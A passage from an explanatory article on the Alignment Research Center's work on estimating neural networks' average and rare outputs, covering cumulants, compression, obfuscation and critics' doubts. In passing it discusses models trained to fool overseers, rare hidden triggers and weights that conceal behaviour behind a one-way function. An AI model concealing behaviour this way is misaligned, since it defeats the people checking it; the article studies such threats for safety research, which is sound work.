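which outputs 1 if all four are on and 0 otherwise. The first three are all on for 1/8 of inputs, and the fourth is then on too, so the mean of y is 1/8.

If the earlier layers instead turn the fourth neuron on when an even number of the others are on, all four can never be on together, and the mean of y is 0.

In both networks, any three of the four neurons are independent. A cumulant of order three or lower involves at most three different neurons, so the two networks have identical cumulants up to that order. The full trace that the algorithm tracks at K = 3 involves at most two neurons, so it is identical too. The algorithm must therefore give both networks the same estimate, even if it has exact values for everything it tracks in this layer, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 1/16 for one of them. The Gaussian formula gives 0.083 for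 both.

Only the fourth-order cumulant κ[b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄] distinguishes the networks. In units of the neurons' standard deviations, it is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. For four different neurons in a random network of width 256, this cumulant would be on the order of 0.0002.

With K = 4, the algorithm tracks this cumulant but would still estimate 0.083 for both networks. The last neuron's input has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and at those values the fourth Hermite coefficient of ReLU happens to be zero, so the fourth-order correction is zero too. With 12 neurons related in the same way, the algorithm would need K = 12 even to distinguish the two networks. At width 256, a table of twelfth-order cumulants has about 8 × 10²⁸ entries. An explanation could instead consist of a list of the 12 neurons and whether the rule is odd or even. The Alignment Research Center suggests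 similar advice on a smaller scale, specifying which covariances or third-order correlations the estimator should track.

With 12 neurons, the conjunction occurs for either one input in 2,048 or none. Missing it would hardly affect an ordinary average, but could make an estimate of how often a rare trigger occurs badly wrong. The example is extreme, since gradient descent has great difficulty learning odd-or-even rules over many inputs. Real trained networks probably contain milder versions of it, with information spread over cumulants of several orders.

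### Random networks as the base case

The Alignment Research Center compares extending the methods to trained networks with a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case and need no explanation. For the inductive step, a second algorithm would update the explanation after each gradient step to identify which higher-order deviations from a Gaussian have become important.

Nobody has published such an update rule for a deep network. The analogy to proof by induction is also imperfect, because an inductive step preserves the claim exactly, while small errors in an explanation could build up over millions of gradient steps.

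One proposal is that the explanation should describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In a simple case, a trained weight matrix might have the form

$$W=G+uv^{\mathsf T},$$

where G has independent random entries and training has produced the vectors u and v. At width 256, the explanation would list the 512 numbers in u and v, while W has 65,536 entries. For activations a, the pre-activations are Ga + u(v·a). An estimator could work out the distribution of the single number v·a in detail and treat the rest as it treats a random layer. The proposal depends on the remainder G really behaving like random weights, and this is untested for deep networks.

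The split into structure and randomness is also why ARC studies random networks first. In a discussion of the contest, an ARC researcher argued that trained networks still contain all the messiness of random ones, with richer structure added. Attempts to interpret a trained network often end with a part that looks messy and complicated, and it is hard to tell whether that part matters. With a reliable method for the random part, researchers could at least check whether they were accounting for the structure as training added it.

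### Compression as the explanation

If structure makes weights predictable, a compressed version of the weights might serve as the explanation. The Alignment Research Center calls a network efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. The approach then has two parts:

1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every network that is not efficiently compressible.
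2. For any other network, use its compressed form as the explanation, and apply the same estimator to that.

Almost all random networks are incompressible, so the hope is that a method for random networks would also work for every incompressible one.

Part of this hope is easy to justify if computing time is unlimited. Suppose an estimator fails badly on one network in 2¹⁰⁰. A program could list all the failures in order and identify each by its position in the list, which takes about 100 bits fewer than writing out the weights. But to make the list, the program would have to compute the true average output of every possible network. The approach needs compressed descriptions that a computer can unpack quickly, and nobody has shown that these exist whenever the estimator fails.

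The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since said that the approach doesn't quite work as stated, because some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose a model begins by applying such a one-way function f to its own weights θ, and its later behaviour depends on f(θ). Training might have tried a trillion settings of θ until f(θ) began with 40 zeros. The zeros could completely change what the model does, but they don't help anyone reconstruct θ quickly from a shorter description. The weights would look random, so the estimator would miss the effect. ARC suggests that the explanation should compress f(θ) instead. The explanation would then have to describe quantities that the model computes as well as the weights, and there is no rule yet for choosing those quantities.

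Ordinary compression is also the wrong measure because it counts random detail as well as structure. No short program prints a typical sequence of a million coin flips, even though "a million coin flips" fully describes its structure. In his 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer points to sophistication, which counts only the information needed to specify a set in which the object is typical. In the example above, it would count u and v but not G.

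Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so it has a very short description. But computing the weights from this description means repeating the whole training run. He suggests an explanation might be a series of programs, starting with a short, slow one and moving to longer, faster ones. He calls many of these ideas half-baked.

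### Why the explanation has to come from training

Winer also gives a reason to build the explanation during training instead of extracting it from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. An observer who follows the training could record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything hides it.

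This argument shows why an explanation might be impossible to recover after training, but it does not show that finding it during training is feasible. According to ARC's earlier post on compression, it is unclear whether a process running alongside training would have enough time to find the right compression.

### Missing ingredients and real-world inputs

Winer lists five ingredients that ARC's full plan for aligning a powerful AI would need. The table gives the state of each in 2026, largely according to him.

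| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Exist for wide random MLPs and some other random problems |
| Tools that detect new structure in the weights and turn it into an explanation | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | A series of definite technical questions, with very little work done |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part, in Winer's view |
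| Mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether outputs look good for the right reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture |

For real-world inputs, Winer proposes using data to learn about the input distribution, then using that knowledge to calculate the model's average output. He argues that this is acceptable despite the rule against generalizing from samples, because gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized real-world data in this way unless someone has deliberately poisoned it.

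He illustrates the idea with T inputs from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1 and the true mean is 0. Averaging ReLU over the inputs gives a squared error of 0.341/T. Estimating the mean and using it in the formula for ReLU's expected value under a Gaussian gives about 0.25/T, which is 27 percent less. For the probability that an input exceeds 3, the second method's squared error is almost 70 times smaller when T is large. The gain depends entirely on the inputs being Gaussian, and this assumption matters most for rare events, where there is hardly any data to check it.

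### Doubts and replies

ARC recommends three posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025, to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. He wrote them before most of the progress described here. His main concern is that no analysis of a network can supply certain facts about the world.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The actual probability depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

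According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate only has to reflect whatever the model itself has learned about the correlation. He finds this reasonable, but doubts that such estimates would be much use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour. He also says that he did not learn in a year at ARC what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense.

A related problem is deciding which facts can be left unexplained. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. Any explanation has to assume some facts like this. But an explanation that can also assume the model behaves well when asked to is useless for safety. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the acceptable assumptions from the unacceptable ones.

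An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the line between what to explain and what to take as given is now clearer. ARC aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. For a chess-playing network, an estimator should predict how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games would. The claim that the model always behaves well would not count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher conceded that these changes make the plan look much more ambitious, and ARC has not yet tested the part that deals with data.

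Matolcsi also doubts that good estimates are possible for large models. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random words, to write at least 100 words and end with a particular threat. This could happen in so many unlikely ways that he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities. He counts the experiments on small transformers as a negative result because importance sampling did better than the method based on ARC's ideas. The later success with rare outputs of random networks weakens this point only a little, because those networks had no learned structure. By his account, ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and he thinks the chance is much lower.

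At least two readers of the contest announcement asked for a version with trained MLPs. ARC replied that such a contest would be harder to design, because once the organisers fix a distribution of trained networks, contestants can use a lot of compute in advance to fit a model that predicts the average output from the weights, and analytic methods would struggle to beat it. One reader had already trained a transformer to extract strings that a ReLU network had memorized, and reported that it was faster than sampling but slower than a gradient-based search. When asked why it was betting on random networks, ARC cited philosophical arguments, examples where the matching sampling principle seems to hold, and the lack of compelling counterexamples. It called the choice a judgment call.

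Winer, who comments online as Mikewins, guesses that many simple trained networks, such as the AlgZoo models, are not much harder to estimate than random MLPs and may be easier. But he says an algorithm that works for any trained network must be harder to find, because it would also have to handle untrained ones. The AlgZoo evidence for his guess is mixed. ARC's analysis easily beats sampling on a model with 10 parameters, but nobody has a competitive estimate for one with 432. However, the larger model has 16 neurons and runs for 10 steps, and cumulant propagation also does badly on random networks that are this narrow for their depth.

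### Random recurrent networks as an intermediate test

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed random recurrent networks as a next problem. These networks are untrained, so they need no explanation, but they apply the same weight matrix at every step. In a random MLP, each layer's weights are independent of the activations that enter it, so the proof can average over the weights one layer at a time. This argument fails for a recurrent network because, after the first step, the activations already depend on the weights that will be applied to them.

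Sharing weights also makes it more likely that structure appears by chance. Suppose a computation needs a certain pattern of weights at each of ten steps, and random weights contain the pattern with probability 1/1,000. A ten-layer MLP has the pattern in every layer with probability 10⁻³⁰. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its probability is 1/1,000.

Recurrent networks are also Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation given suitable weights and enough steps. This connects them to the compression approach. If every network has a compressed form that looks random, and a recurrent network can run that form, then an estimator for random recurrent networks might also handle structured networks. ARC thinks solving this case could be major progress towards the general principle.

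Winer is less enthusiastic about wide random recurrent networks as a test, because they also behave like Gaussian processes when one averages over their weights, and trained deep networks do not. He would rather move soon to problems without this property, to find out whether the approach can work there. He mentions random Boolean circuits, narrow MLPs, and wide MLPs trained in a way that removes the Gaussian behaviour. Only the last of these would contain learned structure.
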